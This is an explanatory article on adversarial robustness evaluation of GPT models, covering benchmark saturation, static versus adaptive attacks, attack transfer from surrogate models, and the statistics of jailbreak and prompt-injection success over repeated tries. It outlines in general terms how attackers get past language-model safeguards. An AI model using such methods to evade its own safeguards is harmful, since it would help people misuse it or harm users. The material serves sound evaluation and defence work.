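# Why GPT models can pass robustness benchmarks and still fail under stronger attacks

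## What a robustness benchmark measures, and what saturation means

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. AI companies and outside researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of attacks with a rule for counting how many succeed. OpenAI's GPT models now score close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, but new attacks still get some of the same models to misbehave.

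In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested two published defences that add or repeat instructions in a language model's prompt. With the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated setting where an AI agent handles things like email, the attackers' success rate was as low as 1%. Against the same defences, it was above 95% when a search program kept revising the attacks in response to the results.

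### Terms

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model err. Most adversarial inputs to language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get help the model is meant to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model break higher-priority instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct injections, in which the user tries to override rules set by OpenAI or an app's developer, from indirect ones, in which the instructions sit in third-party content, such as a web page or email that an agent opens while working for a user. Jailbreaks mostly yield content that could harm the public, as Nasr and colleagues point out, while injections tend to hurt particular users by leaking their data or deleting their files.

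The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks or scenarios in which the attacker gets the unwanted result. Some developers instead report the defender success rate, the share in which the model resists. The two figures add up to 100% only if both count the same thing. In one of its tests, OpenAI counts each refused attack separately, while in another it counts a success only when the model withstands all n attempts.

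A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, which is how many attempts, how much computing or how much money the attacker may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Some attackers can inspect a model's internal weights, some see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and an ordinary ChatGPT user sees only the reply.

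In a static test, the evaluator fixed the attack inputs before seeing the model under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the input in response to the defence or to the model's answers. The difference matters because robustness is a worst-case property. For an image classifier f, Carlini and colleagues give one common definition as the average, over images x with correct labels y, of

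max L(f(x′), y)

where L measures the error and the maximum runs over every altered image x′ within a permitted distance of x. Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly, so testers approximate it by attacking as hard as they can. Random sampling is a poor substitute. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, whereas someone who searches for it on purpose may find it.

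### The parts of a benchmark

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks an attack success rate down into the steps that produce it. The evaluator starts with a base request that the model should refuse or, for prompt injection, a scenario that combines a legitimate task with something the attacker wants. An attack method rewrites the request. The target system, running under particular settings, answers the rewritten version. A human or automated grader marks the answer as a success or failure for the attacker, and an aggregation rule combines the marks into one number.

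A benchmark from the consortium MLCommons has all of these parts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight models whose weights anyone can download. The test used 264 base requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The models received each request as written and then as rewritten by known jailbreak methods. A panel of language models, which the researchers had calibrated against human judgements, graded the answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the original requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. The benchmark's headline metric, the "resilience gap", is the difference between these two rates, here 7.57 percentage points.

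Each part of a benchmark can make a model look stronger than it is. If all the requests are harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared four very different models on requests in encoded text. Their scores fell within 0.08 of one another on the harmful requests but spanned two-thirds of the range on the harmless ones. An evaluator who looked only at the harmful requests would have rated the four models about equal.

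Published attack prompts can also make a benchmark misleading, because developers can train a model on them and raise its score without making it harder to attack in general. This is one reason Maple and colleagues keep their attack set private. Even with a private set, three of the five larger models they tested oddly gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Real robustness would explain this, but so would a failure to understand the rewritten requests, a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, harmful or not, or an effect of the grader or the text-generation settings.

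The tested model needs an exact description because a hosted model's behaviour can change over time. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that researchers report the version, date and settings, and repeat tests of closed models over time. A good result for an earlier version may be weak evidence of the current version's robustness.

Grading errors can understate or overstate attack success. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the automated grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for each defence. The language models that graded answers for MLCommons, by contrast, tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

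An attack success rate depends on the rule for counting success. An attacker who gets through once in ten tries has a 10% success rate per attempt, but has fully succeeded if one success is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates based on different rules to a medical study that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. The metric also has to fit the harm. Producing unsafe text is a different outcome from sending an unauthorised email, and an agent with a low score for harmful text may still have silently altered a database query.

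### The model and the system around it

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra's main model against jailbreaks without its production safeguards, and the system card warns that the results cover only one layer of defence. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes the other layers, which are system-level classifiers, followed by offline detection and threat disruption. So an attack that beats the bare model may fail against the product. Conversely, a filter that detects a benchmark's familiar attacks can give a system an excellent score even if the underlying model would fail against any attack the filter missed.

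*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues for testing whole systems under realistic threat models. Such tests come closer to measuring what a user or regulator wants to know, but they take a lot of work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that evaluating all safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes how a developer could test them separately and combine the results to estimate how much they slow an attacker down.

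Safeguards need to be combined with care, because the number of layers is a poor measure of protection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the most capable attacker succeeded about 74% of the time against an undefended model. Only a guard model, a separate model that screens for unsafe content, reduced that rate substantially, to 3%. Five of the six other safeguards produced no clear change.

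### Two ways to reach the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when recent models score so near its limit that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is about 0.78, which counts as high, when the gap is half a standard error, and about 0.02 when the gap is two standard errors. They also require the leading scores to be near the highest level anyone has observed. If the top models bunch together at a lower level, they call this stagnation.

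Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. Most of the 60 test ability, not safety. The exact count depends on the study's formula, which treats a test of n items as though it had only √n, widening the error bars and raising the saturation index. Using the full n moved most benchmarks to a different saturation band but left their order much the same.

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is neutral, since it may mean that models have mastered a task or that the test has lost its power to measure. When a robustness test saturates, either the threat has been dealt with or the attacks are out of date. Attacks can go out of date without anyone cheating. Those that worked on one generation of models become public, developers train the next generation to resist them, and the test keeps using them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8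 Models* (2026) describes this pattern in two models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Safety training appears to have largely closed the well-documented holes that static attacks exploit, but adaptive attacks still get through. Closing those holes is a real gain, but it is weak evidence that a model will resist other kinds of attack.

Models with the same near-perfect score on a fixed benchmark can differ in how well they resist stronger attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested several models on fixed attack templates and then against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. Against GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, 12.2% of the fixed attacks and 94% of the adaptive ones succeeded. After the same protective training, GPT-OSS-20B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning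 both had an attack success rate of 0% on the fixed test. Under the adaptive attacker, GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 1%, while Phi-4-reasoning's was 15.3%, down from 97% before training.

The gap between static and adaptive results is often smaller than in the AgentDojo example. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack against each of a range of defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on another it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences with the best static scores still let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. A low success rate for static attacks is therefore weak grounds for choosing between defences, even where the average gap is moderate.

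### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this from programs that recognise images. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make such a program mislabel a picture. The standard way to find these changes is to calculate the model's gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the error, and use it to adjust the image step by step so that the error grows.

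Researchers proposed defences quickly, and many were soon broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts early work in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods. A year after that work, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradients that standard attacks use to find inputs that fool the classifier. Those inputs still existed, and attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

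Adversarial training, which generates fresh attacks during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly, was the one approach that held up. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on a common set of small photographs, while four of the broken defences kept between 0% and 9%.

According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences whose inventors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers still circumvented thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been through such a test. A common fault was to reuse an attack adapted to an older defence without asking how it should change for the new one. An evaluation described as adaptive can therefore still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the inventors had not shown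 what they claimed, not that the underlying techniques were worthless. Robustness is also harder to show than to disprove, because a defender has to rule out every attack and a single successful one is enough to refute the claim.

Even the defences that survived stronger attacks have limits. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against kinds of attack that were not used in training. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, but the proof usually covers only some of the changes that are too small for a person to notice.

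### Why language is harder to test

Image researchers could agree on limits for attacks, and a typical threat model let the attacker shift each pixel by no more than 8 steps out of 255. For text, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that any input might draw out a harmful answer, so researchers almost always leave the space of attacks unlimited. Success is also harder to judge than with a mislabeled photograph, because two careful people may disagree about whether a paragraph of chemistry would help anyone do harm.

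Searching that space takes a lot of computation. Gradients give much less guidance for text than for images, because words can't be changed smoothly the way pixels can. Nasr and colleagues cite one well-known automated method that uses roughly 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people routinely do better by creative trial and error, whereas for images, programs that needed little computation beat any human attacker. Testers of language models therefore have no standard automated attack strong enough that its failure would be good evidence of robustness.

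Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the language problem may be simpler in one respect. A jailbreak defence has to prevent a behaviour in any context, whereas an image classifier must label every picture correctly. That might make a solution easier to build, but it would be no easier to verify.

Benchmark designers have known about the problem for some time. *JailbreakBench* (2024), an early open benchmark, accepts adaptive attacks and archives the inputs they produce to give researchers a stable basis for comparison. But an attack tailored to one model becomes a fixed input for every later model once it is archived.

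## The first GPT finding: strong on AdvGLUE, weak against newly made attacks

AdvGLUE, a benchmark from 2021, is a fixed set of this kind. Its automated attacks were designed against older language models, and other tests later reused them on GPT models. In 2023, GPT-4 beat the best score on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard, then lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on a newer set of attacks. This was an early case of a GPT model that looked robust on an old test and much weaker on a new one. The result is dated, since the GPT versions are from March 2023, and the attacks caused wrong answers to reading exercises, not harmful replies.

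### What AdvGLUE contains

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a standard set of short language tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built adversarial versions of five of them in *Adversarial GLUE*. One task asks whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. Another, known as QQP, asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The other three test inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A successful attack rewords the text in a way that changes the model's answer but not the right answer.

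The team drew on 14 sources of such examples. Some were automated methods that replace words with typos or near-synonyms, rephrase the sentence, or add irrelevant text. The others were earlier collections of examples written by hand or generated from hand-made templates. The automated methods that search for a damaging change need a model to attack, and the team used BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller models that predate GPT-3, and a combination of several RoBERTa models.

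About 90% of the automated examples failed the team's checks. An example made against one of the three targets had to fool the other two as well, and a word-level attack could change no more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, and the team kept it only if at least four of them chose the original label. The team did not put the distracting additions or the human-written examples through this process, because it already considered their labels reliable.

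Models of the time did badly on the remaining examples. ELECTRA, which averaged 93.16 on GLUE, averaged 41.69 on AdvGLUE. BERT did worse than random guessing on every task, but many of the examples had been included because they fooled a BERT model.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on old and new attacks

Boxin Wang, the first author of the AdvGLUE paper, also co-led *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a much broader study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that examined eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and adversarial robustness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, places *DecodingTrust* among the first broad evaluations of proprietary models.

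The robustness tests had three scenarios. In the first, the models answered AdvGLUE questions after a plain instruction. In the second, they answered the same questions after a fuller instruction or a warning that someone might have tampered with the text. The third used new attacks.

With the best instruction for each model, GPT-4 averaged 78.41% on AdvGLUE and GPT-3.5 averaged 67.37%, compared with 65.77% for the top model on the leaderboard. The leaderboard model did better than both GPT models on unaltered text, at 92.66%, but it lost about 27 points under attack, while GPT-4 lost 9 or 10. Warning the models about tampering raised GPT-4's average by only about a quarter of a point and lowered GPT-3.5's by about three.

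The GPT models' scores may not be comparable with the leaderboard's, because the two groups of models may have been tested on different examples. *DecodingTrust* describes its AdvGLUE scores as test-set results, but its cost table lists only 738 AdvGLUE prompts per run, and the test set has 4,978 examples, which its makers keep hidden. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) had used AdvGLUE's small public development set because the test set was not available, and *DecodingTrust* may have done the same. If so, the GPT models could have seen those examples in training.

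For the third scenario, the researchers built a new test set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking three models whose weights anyone could download: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. They used five word-level attack methods, adapted to models that write out their answers, and guided the search with the probability the open model gave to each possible answer. They then gave the altered text to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal workings they could not see. The table below shows average accuracy across the tasks. The first two rows use the plain instruction.

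| Text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.14% | 87.61% |
| AdvGLUE | 67.37% | 78.18% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 59.73% | 63.34% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 50.42% | 58.99% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 49.23% | 55.64% |

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When classifying opinions as positive or negative, both GPT models did better on all three new sets than on AdvGLUE. On QQP, GPT-4's score fell from 92.18% on AdvGLUE to 23.14% on the examples made against Alpaca, which accounts for about half of the fall in its average.

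The study's best-known robustness figure also comes from QQP. When a method called SemAttack altered question pairs to fool Alpaca, 89.2% of the altered pairs also fooled GPT-4. The paper doesn't give the count behind this rate, but its percentages and totals are consistent with 347 failures on 389 pairs. This rate is the highest of 90 for GPT-4, one for each combination of attack, source model and task (with one inference task split in two). When SemAttack altered QQP pairs to fool Vicuna instead, only 26% fooled GPT-4. The paper also highlights a 100% success rate for another attack against GPT-3.5, and the same arithmetic suggests that this rate comes from four examples.

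### Why an attack on one model can fool another

Someone who can't see inside GPT-4 can still develop an attack on another model, called a surrogate, and try the results on GPT-4. If the attack works there too, researchers say that it transfers. *Adversarial GLUE* attributes transfer to biases that different models share. Models that learn from similar text probably pick up similar shortcuts, such as judging a review by a few telltale words, so changing those words can mislead several models at once. Attacks can transfer even between models that aren't closely related. ELECTRA wasn't used to make AdvGLUE, yet it scored lower there than a RoBERTa model did.

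Training one model on another's output may make attacks transfer more easily between them. Alpaca was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, and the examples made against Alpaca hurt the GPT models most.

A transfer result is only a lower limit on what a direct attacker could do. For a given sentence, the transferred version x_t is just one of the altered versions x′ that an attacker could submit. In the notation of the worst-case definition given earlier,

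L(f(x_t), y) ≤ max L(f(x′), y)

An attacker who could query GPT-4 could start with x_t and try something else if it failed. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would withstand an attack made for it. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) reports that attacks aimed directly at GPT-3.5 succeeded much more often than the ready-made examples in AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Later adaptive attacks on language-model defences also exploited the attacker's ability to try something else after a failure.

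### Wrong labels and selected examples

The lower limit holds only if the attack leaves the right answer unchanged. Suppose an attack replaces a word in one of two questions that mean the same thing, and the new word changes that question's meaning. The questions no longer match, so the correct answer is now "no". If GPT-4 answers "no", the benchmark counts that correct answer as a successful attack.

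The AdvGLUE team had warned that unreliable labels make models look less robust than they are, which is why it paid people to check them. *DecodingTrust* describes no such check for AdvGLUE++. The omission matters most for QQP, where AdvGLUE's filters had thrown out 96% of the successful automated attacks, more than for any other task. (Some of those went because they failed to transfer, not because of their labels.)

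The QQP scores look odd because both GPT models were right on under a quarter of the examples made against Alpaca, when guessing on this yes-or-no task should get about half right. On the SemAttack pairs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem to have got 346 and 347 out of 389 wrong, although GPT-4 was generally the stronger model. Many wrong labels would produce this pattern, but so would attacks that push every model towards the same wrong answer. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

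Studies with human readers suggest that wrong labels are common in adversarially altered text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) asked 378 people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Participants chose the official label for 88.78% of the original texts but only 71.86% of the altered ones. For the three attacks also used in AdvGLUE++, the figure ranged from 63.5% to 85.9%. In *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, crowd workers checked 5,581 texts and found that 67.6% had kept their label. Neither study covers QQP or AdvGLUE++ itself, so their error rates can't be used to correct the GPT scores.

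Some of the weakness was certainly real. *DecodingTrust* shows cases where GPT-4 reversed its answer after a single typo or near-synonym that wouldn't confuse a human reader. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), which covers older classifiers, notes that automated attacks succeed far less often once researchers make them preserve meaning, so published success rates may be too high. But people who changed words by hand still fooled a classifier about half the time, and needed only about 11 tries on average.

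The way success is counted also raises the success rates. *DecodingTrust* counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, including mistakes the model would have made anyway, and GPT-4 got about 12% of the unaltered questions wrong. AdvGLUE++ probably also leaves out altered sentences that failed to fool the model they were made against, which raises the rates further. If an attack fools Alpaca on 40 of 100 sentences, and 30 of those 40 altered sentences also fool GPT-4, the transfer rate is 75%, even though the attacker has fooled GPT-4 on only 30 of the original 100. For QQP, AdvGLUE++ contains 1,080 examples made against Alpaca and 5,701 made against Vicuna, a difference that is hard to explain unless the researchers discarded many failed attempts.

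On AdvGLUE, by contrast, selection may have favored GPT-4. The benchmark's automated examples had to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and nobody chose them for their effect on GPT-4. GPT-4's lead over older models there may therefore come partly from being less similar to BERT and RoBERTa.

So the drop from 78% to 56% reflects at least two changes, because the attacks came from newer models and no human had removed the bad examples. The drop is good evidence that AdvGLUE overstated GPT-4's robustness, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

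### Later GPT versions, and whether wrong labels predict misuse

OpenAI kept updating these models, and Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tracked the changes in *Robustness Over Time*. A later revision covers three versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4 and three of GPT-4o, the most recent from November 2024. The researchers used altered questions from AdvGLUE and altered task instructions from another collection, all made with surrogate models. They also ran three automated, adaptive jailbreak methods.

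Newer versions were not always more robust. The last of the four GPT-4 versions did worst on most of the altered-text tests when given no worked examples. The newest GPT-4o handled altered text no better than its predecessors, and its accuracy on one inference task with altered instructions was 83.0%, down from 88.9% for the first GPT-4o. None of these attacks was made for a GPT model, so the scores don't show how well each version would withstand an attack designed for it.

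The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave the most extreme result. With altered instructions, it classified only 3.8% of opinions correctly, compared with 43.0% and 55.6% for the versions before and after it. But it got only 18.9% right even when nothing was altered. Liu and colleagues read its answers and found that it often ignored the required format, so the low score was largely a failure to follow instructions. An attack success rate alone would not have shown this.

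The same version was the best of the three GPT-3.5 models at resisting jailbreaks. The newest GPT-4o also resisted jailbreaks better than earlier ones, though it had not improved on altered text. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety measures can harm performance on other tasks. They could not inspect OpenAI's training, so they trained a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 20,000 safety examples. Under one jailbreak method, the model then rejected 86% of harmful requests, up from 17%. Its score on the opinion task fell from 84% to 52%, although two inference scores that had been close to zero rose slightly.

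*DecodingTrust* found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE but was easier to jailbreak, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. A model's accuracy on altered sentences is therefore weak evidence of whether it will refuse harmful requests.

When a model works as a filter, misclassification can itself be a security problem, because someone who spreads spam or hate speech wants the filter to label it as harmless. But as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, the text still has to work on its readers. Their participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer, so many of those texts would be poor at deceiving people.

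### The turn to jailbreaks and prompt injection

By 2024 much of the field had moved to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are closer to what a real attacker wants from a chatbot or agent. Liu and colleagues describe jailbreaks as one of the most fashionable topics in language-model safety that year, and think OpenAI was bound to work on them. The shift made grading harder, because grading AdvGLUE had only required comparing two labels.

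The older sets are still in use. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists them beside jailbreak benchmarks, and the testing platform in *aiXamine* (2025) combines 576 AdvGLUE prompts with jailbreak tests in a single robustness score. GPT versions ranked so differently on the two kinds of test that this average could hide a serious weakness in either. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ more narrowly, to study how compressing a model affects its robustness. Wrong labels should matter less there because they lower the scores of both the original and the compressed model.

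## The arithmetic: why a fixed test gives an optimistic figure

Even if every label in AdvGLUE++ were right, a score on a fixed set of attacks would still tend to overstate the model's robustness. The reasons are the definition of robustness, the way people collect attacks, and how quickly small failure rates add up when an attacker can try again.

### A sample can't exceed the worst case

Security researchers judge a defence by the strongest attacker it is meant to withstand. Nasr and colleagues note that in cryptography, a formal definition of security covers every attacker within a stated limit on computation. The worst-case definition given earlier for images also applies to language models, except that an attack has a probability of working because a model's replies are partly random. Let p(s, a) be the probability that attack a succeeds in scenario s, and let A be the set of all attacks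 within the attacker's budget. The worst-case risk in scenario s is the largest value of p(s, a) over all attacks a in A.

A benchmark tries only a subset of those attacks, T. For any scenario,

average over T ≤ maximum over T ≤ maximum over A

The true success rate of the tested attacks can't exceed the worst-case rate, so the robustness score based on them is either correct or too high. Adding weak attacks to a benchmark raises the average robustness score without making the model safer.

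A measured failure rate can still be too high by chance in a small sample, or because the grader marks harmless answers as harmful. It can also greatly exceed the failure rate in ordinary use, even when it understates what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI warns that older models' results on its deliberately hard jailbreak prompts don't represent their performance on real traffic.

### Selection lowers the figure further

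Benchmark designers rarely draw T at random from A. As noted earlier, they mostly reuse old attacks that developers have since trained against.

Suppose that 1,000 attacks work on an old model and testers have found 200 of them. The developer trains a new model on those 200, and it resists 198 of them. Because of this training, it also resists half of the 800 undiscovered attacks. A benchmark made of the 200 known attacks gives an attack success rate of 1%, but 402 (about 40%) of the original 1,000 attacks still work. The training helped a lot, but much less than the benchmark result implies.

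Luck in collecting the test prompts can create an apparent gain without any training. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of working on each try. Testers run each prompt once against the old model and keep the 100 or so that succeed, so the old model has failed on every prompt in the test. An equally vulnerable new model would fail on about one of them, and so would the old model if the testers ran it again. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh runs of both models.

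Testing with a held-out attacker, whose attacks the developer never used in training, reduces the first of these problems. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra from such an attacker. But the attackers that wrote the prompts were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the tests leave out any attack that only a search against Astra itself would find.

### Success within k tries

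In one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, and in another it resisted 99.99% of direct ones. The failure rates are 0.21% and 0.01%. If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is about 88% when p is 0.21% and about 10% when p is 0.01%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes roughly 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

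Whether an attacker gets 1,000 tries depends on the setting. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep going until the provider notices. The author of a malicious web page may get a single chance with each visiting agent, but there may be many agents. The value of an improvement also depends on the number of tries. Cutting the failure rate from 4% to 0.2% lowers the chance of at least one success in ten tries from 34% to 2%. Over 1,000 tries, the chance falls only from near certainty to 86%.

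The formula holds only if the tries are independent. Real tries may not be, so an attacker can do worse or better than it predicts. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating the input gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better with every try, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that adaptive attacks need not follow the formula.

Some researchers also use "success at k" for a different quantity. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k tries succeed, to measure how reliable an attack is. If each try has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. A rate that falls as k grows is probably of this second kind, and it is a poor guide to whether an attacker who needs one success will get it.

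### Why the average failure rate isn't enough

The 88% figure also assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. Suppose instead that a tenth of scenarios fail 5% of the time and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 0.5%. The table compares this case with one in which every scenario fails 0.5% of the time.

| Tries per scenario | Every scenario fails 0.5% of the time | One in ten fails 5% of the time, the rest never |
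|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 10.0% |

These two models get the same score on a single-try test, but at 100 tries one is four times as vulnerable as the other. In the uneven case, the extra tries soon break nearly all the weak scenarios, and further tries add nothing.

If tries are independent, putting the average failure rate into the formula never underestimates the chance of at least one failure. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so variation in p between scenarios can only lower the result for a given average. With an average failure rate of 0.21% per try, the rate over 1,000 tries could be anywhere from 0.21% to 88%. It would be 0.21% if that share of scenarios always failed and the rest never did.

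The simple formula is right, however, for an attacker who makes one try at each of many randomly chosen scenarios, because each try has the average chance of success no matter how unevenly the risk is spread. So 88% would be a fair estimate for someone who plants one injection in front of each of 1,000 randomly chosen agents and needs only one of them to follow it, but it could be far too high for someone who wants a particular target.

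To estimate the second kind of risk, evaluators have to try each scenario several times, work out its own chance of falling within k tries, and then average those chances. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe the standard estimator. For a scenario with s successes in b recorded tries, it is

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

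where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from b. This is the chance that k tries picked at random from the record include at least one success. Two successes in 100 tries, for instance, give 19% at k = 10. The estimator is unbiased but works only when k is no larger than b, so it can't turn 100 recorded tries into a figure for 1,000.

### What a clean result can rule out

A test with no failures still leaves room for a true failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

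p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%. Bringing it down to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Comparing two strong models is just as hard. On a 500-item test, a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% will fail once on average, and a model with a rate of 0.5% will fail 2.5 times. The weaker model would match or beat the stronger one in about 30% of such comparisons. An evaluator would need about 6,000 independent trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rankings that depend on a few tenths of a percentage point on a 500-item test are therefore mostly noise.

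Repeated tries at the same scenario don't count as independent trials in this calculation, so ten tries at each of 30 scenarios give a sample of 30, not 300. Even if the evaluator knew that none of the 30 was breakable, up to 9.5% of all scenarios could still be. Ten tries without a failure fall far short of showing that a scenario is unbreakable, because its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

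All these limits cover only attacks from the same source as the sample. In the AgentDojo example at the start, a confidence interval around the 1% success rate could have been correct for the ready-made attacks, but it would not have applied to the search program's attacks. More trials of the same kind narrow the interval without making it more relevant to a new attacker. Similarly, in one test GPT-6 Astra never attacked two decoy services planted around difficult hacking challenges, and OpenAI calls this result limited evidence about other tasks.

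### How success grows with the number of tries

Running thousands of tries per scenario is expensive, so several teams have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-analysed records of repeated jailbreak attempts on models including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, covering 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Each request followed the simple formula, so the chance that no attempt had succeeded shrank by a constant factor with every try. The average success rate across requests rose much more slowly. Once most requests had succeeded at least once, the share that had not shrank roughly in proportion to k^(−b) after k tries, a pattern called a power law, where b is a constant that differs between models.

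The gap between the two curves comes from a tail of very hard requests. Easy requests succeed early, and after that the average depends on requests that might take thousands of tries. One small Llama model had no such tail, because every request succeeded within the attempt budget, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a fixed power law. It finds that most fits are limited by their small set of prompts, 400 in this case. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and when only it and a few others are left, the average starts to follow their faster curve. The top end of a published curve may therefore reflect the size of the benchmark more than the model.

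The obvious way to extrapolate to more tries is to measure each request's success rate, apply the formula to each, and average the results. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with 100 tries per request. Its estimates of the success rate at 1,000 tries were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and were nearly always too low. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per try will usually show no successes in 100 tries, so the method estimates its success rate as zero, although 1,000 tries would produce at least one success 63% of the time.

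Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts of successes. One of its two parameters, α, sets how fast the unbroken share shrinks. If S(n) is the measured success rate after n tries, the prediction for a larger number N is

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

If attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.3, then 40% of requests have not yet been broken. A tenfold increase in tries halves that share, so the predicted success rate after 1,000 tries is 80%.

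The team tried this with three attack programs, two graders and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and a small Llama. The average error fell to 1.66 points. The largest error was about 6 points, for GPT-4.1-mini, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, so even the better method tended to give optimistic figures. The fitted values are specific to one combination of attacker, model, grader and set of requests, and changing any of these can change the forecast.

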